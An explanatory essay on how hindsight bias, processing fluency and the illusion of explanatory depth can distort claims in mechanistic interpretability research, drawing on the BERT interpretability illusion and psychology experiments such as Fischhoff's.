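# How to guard mechanistic interpretability against explanations that seem obvious only in hindsight

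## What an interpretability claim is, and where hindsight enters

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce it. Developers design the training procedure but do not write the computation it produces, and in most cases they do not know what that computation is. Research on the subject predates the field's fairly recent name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, traces it from 1980s work on how networks spread a concept across many units, through pictures of what image networks respond to, to current studies of large language models.

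Much mechanistic interpretability research produces post hoc explanations, meaning ones that a researcher forms after seeing the result. For example, a researcher might notice that one part of a network responds to certain texts and then work out why. Such an explanation may be correct. It may also feel obvious even though nobody would have predicted it, but false explanations can feel obvious too.

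### The parts of a network and the tools for reading them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on lists of numbers, called vectors. An activation is the number or vector that a part of the network produces on a given input. A neuron is the smallest such part and produces a single number.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector and adds to it, so the vector after the last layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers added. Two kinds of component make these additions. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, such as from a name to a later word that depends on it. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position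 separately, and "neuron" usually means a unit inside an MLP.

Many neurons seem not to stand for a single concept. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore also study directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. A feature is a neuron or a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activation should predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the feature should change the related behaviour. The first is much easier to show than the second. A circuit is a set of connected parts that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. In the best-known example, two attention heads work together to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

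Two tools help researchers find features. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the tense of a sentence, off a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but doesn't show whether the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The rewriting loses some information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers put a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

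The remaining tools are causal interventions, in which a researcher changes a part and measures how the network's behaviour changes. Ablation removes a part's activation, often by setting it to zero. Activation patching replaces a part's activation with the one the same part produced on a different input.

### From a first look to a published claim

Researchers usually begin by picking a behaviour or a part of the network, recording activations on a large body of text, and reading the passages on which the part is most active, called its top-activating examples. The passages seem to have something in common, so the researchers name the part. They then develop an explanation of what it does for the network, which they may later test.

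The first half of this route misled people studying BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied the vector that BERT's last layer produces at a special marker attached to each input, which researchers often treat as a summary of the whole sentence. They called each coordinate of this vector a neuron, a looser use of the word than the one above. For a given neuron, they took the sentences in a dataset that produced its highest values, and human annotators looked for what those sentences shared. Repeating this with other datasets gave strikingly different meanings for the same neuron, even though BERT itself had not changed. Neuron 221, for example, seemed to stand for a different concept in each of three datasets.

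A little algebra shows how this can happen. Write a sentence's vector as x and a direction as w. The activation along that direction is the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and a single neuron is the case in which every weight but one is zero. A search for top-activating examples returns the sentences that lie furthest along w. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences with similar meanings tend to lie near one another, so the few furthest along w are often neighbours that share a topic, whatever w is. The illusion also arises because common datasets cover only narrow parts of possible English, so the sentences furthest along w differ from one dataset to another. For example, if one dataset contained cookery questions and another contained match reports, the same direction might return questions about bread from the first and reports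 of late goals from the second. A reader could easily name the direction from either list, but that name would not fit the results from the other dataset.

If this is right, directions chosen at random should also produce tidy lists, and in the BERT study they did so as well as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that the neurons encoded something far more complex than the single simple concept each list suggested.

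Knowledge of the result can shape a claim at every stage of this route, even before anyone has proposed an explanation. Researchers tend to single out a neuron because its top examples are striking, and they don't mention the hundreds with dull or confusing lists. If someone had searched only one dataset and written up neuron 221 because its list was clean, readers could not have seen that selection. The choice of dataset is a similar selection. In this case it determined what the neuron seemed to mean, even though it looks like a technical detail.

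Next, the list is given a label, which affects how people read the doubtful items on it, and a sentence that fits loosely starts to count as a hit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that looking over visualisations can act as "a Rorschach test for a researcher", reinforcing what the researcher already believes. Sharkey and colleagues add that people project human concepts onto networks that may be using unfamiliar ones. Someone who believes that a neuron detects questions about bread can then easily explain why a language model would have one, and someone who believes the same neuron detects late goals can explain that just as easily.

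Hindsight can also bias how an explanation is tested. A researcher who has already seen how a part behaves can, without any bad intent, choose a test that the explanation will pass, or decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results. In circuit research, teams usually go through several rounds of guessing and checking before they are satisfied, but Sharkey and colleagues note that papers rarely show these rounds and present only the final description. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the published explanation was the first idea or a later one. They also find that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

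Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, count the BERT study among the observations that turned researchers away from neurons. But they report that the MLP neurons they examined contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote descriptions of neurons in one open model and gave them to a second model as judge. Using only a neuron's description, the judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a much better kind of evidence than a tidy list, but it concerns MLP neurons, so it does not overturn a finding about coordinates of BERT's final vector.

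In a reply to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) returns to the old question about data, asking which prompts and documents the results depend on and whether those results would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. The results may also depend on the choice of model. Tigges and colleagues found that their model needs only a small share of its neurons on any given token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models and found that this share falls as models grow, but the number of neurons needed rises, by a factor of about twenty between the smallest and the largest Gemma 3 model.

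First impressions can also make neurons seem less coherent than they are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily, and that architectural problems and weak tools made the late layers of one much-studied image network look incoherent. If so, "this neuron is a jumble" was also an explanation that people came up with after looking at pictures.

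### Three errors that go by the name of hindsight

People use "hindsight" for three different mistakes, and a researcher can make any one of them without the other two.

One mistake is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a known result as more predictable than it was. Psychologists have studied it experimentally since the 1970s. An annotator who has just read a clean list for neuron 221 may think that of course a language model would have a neuron for that. The annotator could be right about the neuron but wrong about what anyone would have said beforehand. The practical harm is that a test starts to look like a formality.

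Presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the evidence as if it had come first misstates the order of events. Suppose a team reads a neuron's top examples, decides that the neuron tracks dates, and then writes that it hypothesised a date neuron and examined the top examples to check. The examples now look like a test that the hypothesis passed, when they are where the hypothesis came from. The team need not suffer from hindsight bias, since its members may remember how surprised they were. They need not be dishonest either, since a paper that leaves out the failed rounds and opens with the final idea gives the same impression.

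The last mistake is to assume that a part exists for the use one has found for it. Suppose neuron 221 had tracked a single concept on every dataset anyone could find. Training might still have produced that pattern as a by-product of something else, much as some traits of animals were never selected for the use they now have. Leavitt and Morcos recall a neuron that responded to sentiment, that is, to whether a text was positive or negative, in a network trained to predict text. Other researchers later ablated it, and the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed. The correlation was real, but its importance to the network is doubtful. (It is not refuted, because other neurons may carry the same information and cover for the missing one.)

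These mistakes need different remedies. Writing a prediction down in advance protects against the first two but doesn't show why a part exists. An ablation provides evidence about whether the network relies on a part, but a team that runs one can still misreport when it thought of the idea.

### What a late explanation still needs

An explanation can be true even if someone thought of it only after seeing the results. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. A rule that accepted only explanations proposed in advance would exclude findings like this one, which are among the most interesting in the field.

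The timing does affect how much the original observation counts as evidence. An observation supports a claim to the extent that it would have been less likely if the claim were false. Tidy lists turn up for random directions in BERT about as readily as for neurons, so a tidy list is about as likely whether or not the neuron encodes the concept, and seeing one should barely change anyone's mind. If the neuron's name also fit sentences from a dataset that nobody had yet searched, that would be stronger evidence, because a wrong name would probably fail there. The question to ask of a post hoc explanation is therefore what further evidence it needs and which results would count against it.

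Leavitt and Morcos had called for this kind of discipline the year before the BERT study appeared. They argued that interpretability research relied too heavily on intuition, and that an evocative picture gives people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful to the network. They advised researchers to be more skeptical of an explanation the more intuitive it feels, though they still saw intuition as the starting point for good hypotheses.

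They also showed how to turn a bad hypothesis into a good one. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how a network functions cannot be shown wrong, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. Predicting that such neurons exist is better but weak, since a few might arise by chance or have no effect on what the network does. Predicting that ablating them will reduce accuracy is better still, because it specifies an experiment and a result. The strongest version predicts that accuracy will fall in proportion to each neuron's selectivity for a feature such as curves, and on images that contain that feature. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that networks rely on directions spread across many neurons. If the rival is right, removing those directions should do more damage than removing single neurons.

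By this standard, the claim that neuron 221 encodes some concept in one dataset is close to the weakest kind. The claim is only that a pattern exists, with no baseline and no rival hypothesis. A stronger claim would have predicted the neuron's activations on other datasets, which is roughly the comparison that exposed the illusion. But readers can't tell from even the strongest kind of hypothesis when it was written. A team can write one, with a rival and a baseline, after seeing the ablation results, and in print it will look exactly like a hypothesis that came first.

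## Why known results look predictable in hindsight

Readers who can't tell when a team thought of its explanation may still have a sense of how predictable the result was, and the team may too. Psychologists have tested such judgments mostly by asking people about wars, elections and medical cases. In most of these experiments, people who knew the outcome thought it had been more likely than people without that knowledge did, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had changed their view.

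### Fischhoff's experiments

The standard experiment comes from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's doctoral research. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), he gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Others described a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

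Fischhoff randomly divided the readers of each passage into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a sentence that presented one of the four possible outcomes as the real one, a different outcome for each group, so three groups received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, in percentages that added up to 100, and rated how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome.

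Readers who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory an average chance of 33.8%, while readers who were told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Readers who were falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among readers who weren't told an outcome. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons like these, being told an outcome raised the chance readers gave it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Only about 2% of the readers who were told an outcome called it certain, so most still thought that another was possible.

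The ending also changed which facts looked important. The passage on the war mentions that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One set of readers rated this fact's relevance on a seven-point scale. The rating was 4.28 without an ending, 5.78 if they believed the British had won, and 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had. A label on a neuron can similarly change how people read its doubtful examples.

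In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that ending 9.2 percentage points more likely than readers who had been given no ending, which was not significantly less than the 10.8-point difference in the first experiment. Another 94 students guessed how students who did not know the ending had answered. Those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. A reviewer who calls a finding unsurprising is making much the same judgment, usually after reading the result in the abstract.

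Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that when people learn an outcome, they immediately fit it into what they already know, with so little effort that they don't notice. Fischhoff also suggests that people may reason backward from the outcome to the situation before it, and compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where you could have got lost.

### Scientific results, and the size of the effect

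Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, studied hindsight judgments about the outcomes of scientific experiments. According to a summary in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), all the participants read how some experiments worked. One group then learned the results, while the other considered the same results only as possibilities. The first group found the results less surprising and thought they were more likely to occur again if the experiments were repeated.

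Psychologists usually report the size of such an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) closely repeated both studies. For the experiment in which Fischhoff had asked students to disregard the ending, they found a d of 0.60 among 890 people. For Slovic and Fischhoff's experiment, they found a d of 0.40 among 608 people. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that the average person who knows the result gives a higher estimate than about two-thirds of the people who don't.

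Other replications have failed. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil, under a plan fixed in advance, and found no difference between the groups. The pooled effect size across all their comparisons was only d = 0.12. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference in another replication of Fischhoff.

Meta-analyses, which combine many studies, give figures in between. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and called the effect small, with a correlation of 0.17, or a d of roughly 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found a d of 0.39 across 95 studies. Only 12 of those 95 were unpublished, so the true average may be lower if studies that found no effect were less likely to be published. The 2004 paper also found larger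 effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories, which seem closer to research findings. The bias is probably real but modest. It would shift the average judgement in a field without showing that any particular researcher was biased.

### Findings that look obvious either way round

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld made a related point without running an experiment. In a review of a large study of American soldiers in the Second World War, he listed several statements as findings, each the opposite of what the study had found, and explained why each was to be expected. One was that better-educated soldiers had shown more neurotic symptoms than less educated ones, supposedly because intellectuals are less stable than the man in the street. Another was that Southerners had coped better than Northerners with the heat of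 the Pacific islands, supposedly because they were used to hot weather. Lazarsfeld told readers only after the list that he had reversed the findings.

Lazarsfeld's list is only a demonstration, because he did not count how many readers agreed with it. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Wong (1995) that tested the idea. Participants read about 12 studies of teaching methods. For each one they saw either the actual outcome or the opposite outcome, with or without an explanation, and rated how obvious it was. Explanations made the outcomes seem more obvious, even though some explained outcomes that had not happened. Lazarsfeld's comments on the soldiers presumably had the same effect. Fischhoff's false endings also came to seem more probable, just as the true ones did.

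Opposite findings about a language model can both seem obvious once they are reported. Suppose a team reports that a model looks up facts in its early layers. A reader can explain this by saying that the later layers need the facts to work with. If the team had instead reported that the lookup happens in the late layers, the reader could say that the model needs the fact only when it is about to produce an answer. Since the reader can explain either result this easily, the ease of the explanation is not evidence for either one.

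### The parts of the bias, and the one that matters for circuits

In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide the bias into three parts. Memory distortion means misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that, given the circumstances, the event had to happen. Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted it oneself.

Experimenters can measure memory distortion only if they have a record of the original forecast. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Fischhoff reports that the same people later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in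 which people gave repeated estimates while they watched an event unfold. Afterwards, the participants remembered the pattern of their growing confidence quite well, but placed each gain earlier than it had occurred. A researcher might likewise remember suspecting a circuit before the experiment that first suggested it.

People see a result as inevitable mainly because they have a causal story for it. Roese and Vohs report that the better the story, the greater the hindsight bias. A surprising result can also increase the bias, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Their belief that they could have foreseen the result depends more on their wish to think well of their own judgement and on how easily the explanation comes to mind.

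These parts can change in different directions. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports an experiment in which people's memories of their expectations shifted toward the outcome, as usual, while their ratings of how inevitable and foreseeable it had been went down. A researcher could therefore remember a forecast perfectly and still misjudge how inevitable the result was, or judge that correctly and misremember the forecast.

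For someone reading a finished circuit diagram, the sense of inevitability is probably the part of hindsight bias that matters most. The reader normally made no forecast, so there is nothing to misremember. The diagram presents a causal story in which one head finds the earlier word, another copies it, and the model outputs it. Roese and Vohs draw on the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that people looking ahead can see how many causes might lead to many outcomes, but people looking back focus on the outcome that occurred and tend to give it a single cause. They call the consequence myopia, because people stop searching once they have one satisfying cause. In circuit research, this would mean that nobody tests the other circuits that could have produced the same behaviour.

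Believing that a result was foreseeable can make people overconfident later. Roese and Vohs describe a horse-racing experiment in which people who had been nudged toward hindsight bias became more confident about similar bets and more willing to make them. A researcher who believes that the last circuit was predictable may similarly trust a guess about the next one and skip the test. The team that found the circuit is also prone to memory distortion, because its members may misremember what they expected along the way, and only a written record can show what those expectations were.

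### When a result should change one's mind

Some of what looks like hindsight bias may be ordinary learning, since it would be odd to learn a result and not revise any beliefs. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate this with an urn that contains an unknown share of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and gets two red and two blue. The fifth ball is blue, which should raise the estimated chance that the next one is blue. If every possible share of blue was equally likely at the start, that chance is (blue balls seen + 1) / (draws + 2), so it rises from 3/6, or 50%, after four draws to 4/7, or about 57%, after five.

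Fischhoff accepted that a reader who learns of a Gurkha victory might be right to raise its probability, and that nobody can say by how much, because the war happened only once. The first experiment alone therefore can't separate learning from bias. The later ones do better because their questions were about things the outcome can't change, such as what a person wrote down before Nixon's trip to China or how other students answered without knowing the ending.

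Slovic and Fischhoff had two groups judge how likely a result was to recur. One group knew that the result had occurred, and the other only supposed that it had. A supposed result, taken seriously, is as informative about future repeats as a real one, so learning from the result can't explain why the groups' judgments differed.

The case for bias is weaker if people can recover their earlier view when asked clearly. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants given hindsight instructions assigned the actual outcome an average probability of 58.9%. When the same people were then asked for a foresight judgement, the average fell to 49.2%, close to the average for foresight judgements in general, even though they still knew the outcome. This differs from Fischhoff's finding. Some of the usual gap between hindsight and foresight judgements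 may therefore come from how people understand the question, since someone asked "how likely was this?" may reasonably use everything they now know. However, asking for a second judgement under new instructions hints that the answer should change, and readers of a paper get no such hint.

Roese and Vohs say that people should use a known result when making decisions about the present and future, but not when judging what someone could have known earlier. For example, researchers who have learned that one small network does modular addition with Fourier transforms should look for Fourier transforms in the next arithmetic network. But they would be wrong to think that they would have looked for them in the first network without knowing the result.

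### Remedies that experimenters have tried

Telling people to disregard the outcome did little to reduce hindsight bias in Fischhoff's experiments. Roese and Vohs recommend "consider the opposite", in which people explain how a different outcome could have come about, or how a different cause could have led to the same one. They describe a study in which some physicians had to give a reason for each of several competing diagnoses after learning which one was correct. These physicians showed less hindsight bias than those without this task, but the bias did not disappear. Slovic and Fischhoff also reduced the bias without eliminating it by asking people to explain how an experiment could have had the opposite result.

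Considering more alternatives does not always help. Sanna and colleagues (2002), whose work Munnich and colleagues summarise, used the Gurkha war again and asked people for either two or ten thoughts about an outcome that had not occurred. People asked for two came to see that outcome as more likely, while people asked for ten came to see it as less likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of the task as a sign that the outcome was implausible. Roese and Vohs therefore suggest considering no more than two or three alternatives. For a circuit, this would mean working out a couple of serious rival explanations and no more.

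Roese and Vohs call the strategy consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. These findings can both be true, because the meta-analysis pooled all kinds of remedies and compared different studies with one another. Remedies that don't work could therefore have hidden the effect of one that does. The meta-analysis does suggest that each remedy needs its own evidence.

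A more recent test is hard to interpret. Munnich and colleagues gave 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students short accounts of four studies, such as one on television and language delay in young children. Only some participants learned the results. All of them explained an alternative outcome before rating how surprising the actual one was and how likely it was to replicate. Munnich and colleagues found little sign of hindsight bias and speculate that explaining the alternative had removed it. That may be right, but there was no comparison group that skipped this step. The participants who didn't know the result had also just explained why it might occur, which could have made it seem likelier to them too.

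It is unclear whether expertise reduces hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that an early meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, while a later one found no relation. In one experiment with a batting simulator, expert baseball players remembered their predictions of where the ball would go more accurately than novices did. Experts seem to do well where feedback is frequent and clear, as it is for weather forecasters and chess players. Interpretability researchers rarely get such feedback, because they seldom write down what circuit they expect, and for most behaviours of large models nobody knows the correct answer.

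### How well AI researchers foresee results

If researchers could foresee most results in their field, the feeling of having known all along would usually be correct. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well researchers predict results. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways to get a language model to break its safety rules, and asked 25 natural language processing researchers which method had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs and spent about nine minutes on each.

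The five experts' majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), which is no better than tossing a coin. Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen on the same pairs, raised accuracy to just 60%. With so few pairs, the panels' true accuracy could plausibly be between about 35% and 63%. Wen and colleagues also describe these pairs as a challenging subset. The experts did not agree much either. Each sided with the panel's majority 75% of the time, but each expert's own vote counts toward that majority, so even five people tossing coins would side with it 69% of the time.

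The experts often misjudged which of two ideas was better when the worse one was more mathematically complex. Evidently, an idea that looks deep can seem promising in advance for poor reasons, just as known results can seem obvious in hindsight.

The outcomes were partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. The system was right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and on 77% of the full set of 1,585. It beat the experts by seven pairs, and some of that lead may be luck, but 77% on the full set is far above chance. On a separate set of unpublished projects, it scored 63.6%. Off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing, even when they could search the same papers. The published record therefore held useful clues, but the experts made little use of them on the pairs they judged.

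Newer work has focused on how well AI systems forecast results. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asks language models to predict which of several training runs will end best, given the early part of each run and a description of what changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose one run to continue from each group, and on average the gap between its choice and the best run was within 1% of the range of the group's results. *TasteVal* (2026) scores models on how well they predict the results of 1,173 machine learning experiments. To estimate how much of a result is chance, it repeats 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. It estimates that even an ideal forecaster would be off by at least a fifth of the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Part of any single result is therefore noise that nobody could have predicted, even if the result looks predictable in hindsight.

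None of these studies asked interpretability researchers to predict what they would find in a network. Wen and colleagues excluded papers on "understanding" topics from their pairs, which probably removed much of the field. Predicting which method wins on a benchmark is a different task from predicting how a model does something, and experts might be better or worse at the second. A direct test could give researchers a behaviour and two candidate circuits, one real and one invented, and ask them to pick the real one. Other researchers would see only one of the two, presented as the finding, and rate how obvious it was. If they rated the invented circuits as obvious as the real ones, this would show that interpretability researchers, like Lazarsfeld's readers, can find a false result obvious.

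## Why explanations that read easily feel true

An invented circuit could seem as obvious as a real one partly because it is just as easy to follow. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily people read, see or understand something. People often mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

A statement is easier to process when, for example, it is clearly printed or the reader has seen it before. The reader notices the ease but not its cause, and mistakenly attributes it to the content. The statement then seems more believable, even though neither clear print nor an earlier reading affects whether it is true.

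### How much ease adds to belief

The classic experiment on print is by Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge the truth of 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half of them about obscure cities. The statements appeared on a white background, some in colours that were easy to read, such as blue and red, and others in colours that were harder to read, such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones more often than that.

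The effect was small, at d = 0.13 according to Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*. By comparison, a meta-analysis of 70 studies put the effect of repeating a statement at 0.49. Other experiments on legibility have found effects from about 0.12 to more than 1. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. After pooling their results with earlier ones, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. Clear type is therefore unlikely to explain much of why people believe a paper.

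The evidence that repetition makes claims feel true is much stronger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an effect of 0.37 (on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d) after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. A claim about a circuit may likewise seem truer to a reader who meets it in an abstract, a figure caption, a talk and a blog post, even though all four rest on one experiment.

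Trusting ease is not foolish in general. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* presents the usual account, in which people learn from experience that ease predicts truth. Silva and colleagues give some reasons why it might. People mostly say what they believe, and a fact has one true version but many false ones, so any particular false version should come up less often. In terms of evidence, what matters is the ratio

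P(easy to process | true) / P(easy to process | false).

If this ratio is above 1, as it may well be in everyday life, ease is evidence of truth. But a team that rewrites its explanation until it reads smoothly would make a false explanation easy to process too. That pushes the ratio towards 1, so ease becomes very weak evidence that the explanation is true.

People can also learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. *Reversing the Truth Effect*, by the psychologist Christian Unkelbach, reports experiments in which participants judged statements whose truth was easy to determine and learned after each one whether they were right. The true statements were always hard to read and the false ones easy to read. When participants then judged statements whose truth they didn't know, they were more likely to judge the hard-to-read ones true. Silva and colleagues found that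 this training worked less well when the cue was repetition. Even so, how people interpret ease of reading seems to depend on feedback, which interpretability researchers rarely get.

### Seeing a pattern after reading its name

Ease can also distort people's judgement of how visible a pattern was. *The role of perceptual difficulty in visual hindsight bias for emotional faces* (Burgess and Lien, 2022) describes a 2004 study of this by Harley, Carlsen and Loftus, who used blurred photographs of celebrities. Each photograph gradually became clearer, and participants stopped it as soon as they recognised the face. Later, in a surprise memory test, they saw each face at its blurriest along with the celebrity's name, and adjusted the blur to where they thought they had recognised it. They chose a blurrier picture than they had needed, and the error was larger for faces that had been harder to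 recognise.

People make the same mistake when judging others. *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists* (Schill, Gray and Brady, 2023) describes a study in which children and adults who knew what a blurry object was overestimated how well their peers could recognise it.

The likely reason is that knowing the name makes the blurred face easier to process, and people attribute that ease to the picture. To test this, experimenters also showed celebrity faces in the reverse order, starting clear and becoming blurred. They asked people to say when they could no longer recognise each face. In the later memory test, these people set the blur accurately. Presumably they could tell that they recognised the blurred face only because they had just seen it clearly, and corrected for it.

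The error can be small. Burgess and Lien showed students angry, neutral and happy faces that went from blurred to clear in 30 steps. In the first experiment, 45 students recognised the emotion at step 21.3 on average, and later remembered recognising it at step 20.4. They showed no bias for happy faces, which were the easiest to recognise. In a second experiment, 100 students did show a bias for happy faces blended with neutral ones to make them harder to read.

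Reading a feature's label before its top-activating examples is much like taking the memory test in these experiments, with the label as the celebrity's name and the passages as the blurred face. Someone who has read the label "questions about bread" may conclude that anyone would have spotted the pattern. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used features of a neural network. If it is right, the error should be worst for features whose examples are hardest to make sense of, which are probably also the most likely to have the wrong label. A simple precaution is to have someone write down what the passages share before seeing the label.

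Knowing what to look for can also help people see something that is really there. Schill and colleagues showed 34 radiologists mammograms that each contained either a mass or a calcification, with varying amounts of noise. They scored how well the radiologists told the two apart, with 0.5 being guessing and 1 being perfect. On the noisiest images, the radiologists scored 0.60 if they had started with the clear version and 0.55 if they had started with the noisy one. A label might similarly help a reader notice a real pattern in a confusing list. But other doctors had already verified what was in each mammogram, and nobody has done that for a newly labelled feature.

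Seeing a pattern with the label also doesn't show that you could have seen it without the label. Schill and colleagues describe a lawsuit over a chest X-ray that a radiologist had called normal. The patient later died of a mass in the chest. A second radiologist, who examined the same X-ray for the lawsuit, could see the mass but had more information than the first.

### Feeling that one understands a mechanism

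People also overestimate how well they understand how things work, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

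Explanations that read easily may feel true partly because people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want to know which buttons to press, and an answer about radio waves wouldn't help them. In a circuit diagram, a caption such as "this head copies the name" describes what the head does. A reader may feel that they know how it does so, although the caption leaves out how the head picks the right name and what happens when there are two. Trying to write out those steps is a quick way to find the gaps.

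Irrelevant detail can add to the feeling of understanding. In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that only restated the finding. Some explanations of each kind also included neuroscience that added nothing to the reasoning. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example about the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, and the bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know. The added neuroscience attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuitry.

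Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students. It did not have this effect on the experts, and it made good explanations less satisfying to them.

Later work mostly supports this, though the effect is smaller than the phrase "seductive allure" suggests. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments, cited by Väth and colleagues, found a mild effect on laypeople. Their own online study of 430 people also found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. Their classroom results differed. Over many years, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 alone and 0.28 with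 neuroscience added, while the bad one averaged −0.04 and 0.07. These results varied a lot between years and concern only one finding, so they don't outweigh the other evidence. Pictures of brains seem to matter less than words about them, since replications with nearly 2,000 people found that adding a picture had close to no effect.

It is less clear why the neuroscience appeals to people. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* reports that people also found longer explanations more satisfying, but Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length did not account for this appeal. They also describe research in which people preferred explanations that referred to a more basic level of science, across several disciplines. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people even prefer an explanation that adds an empty label for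 the thing it explains.

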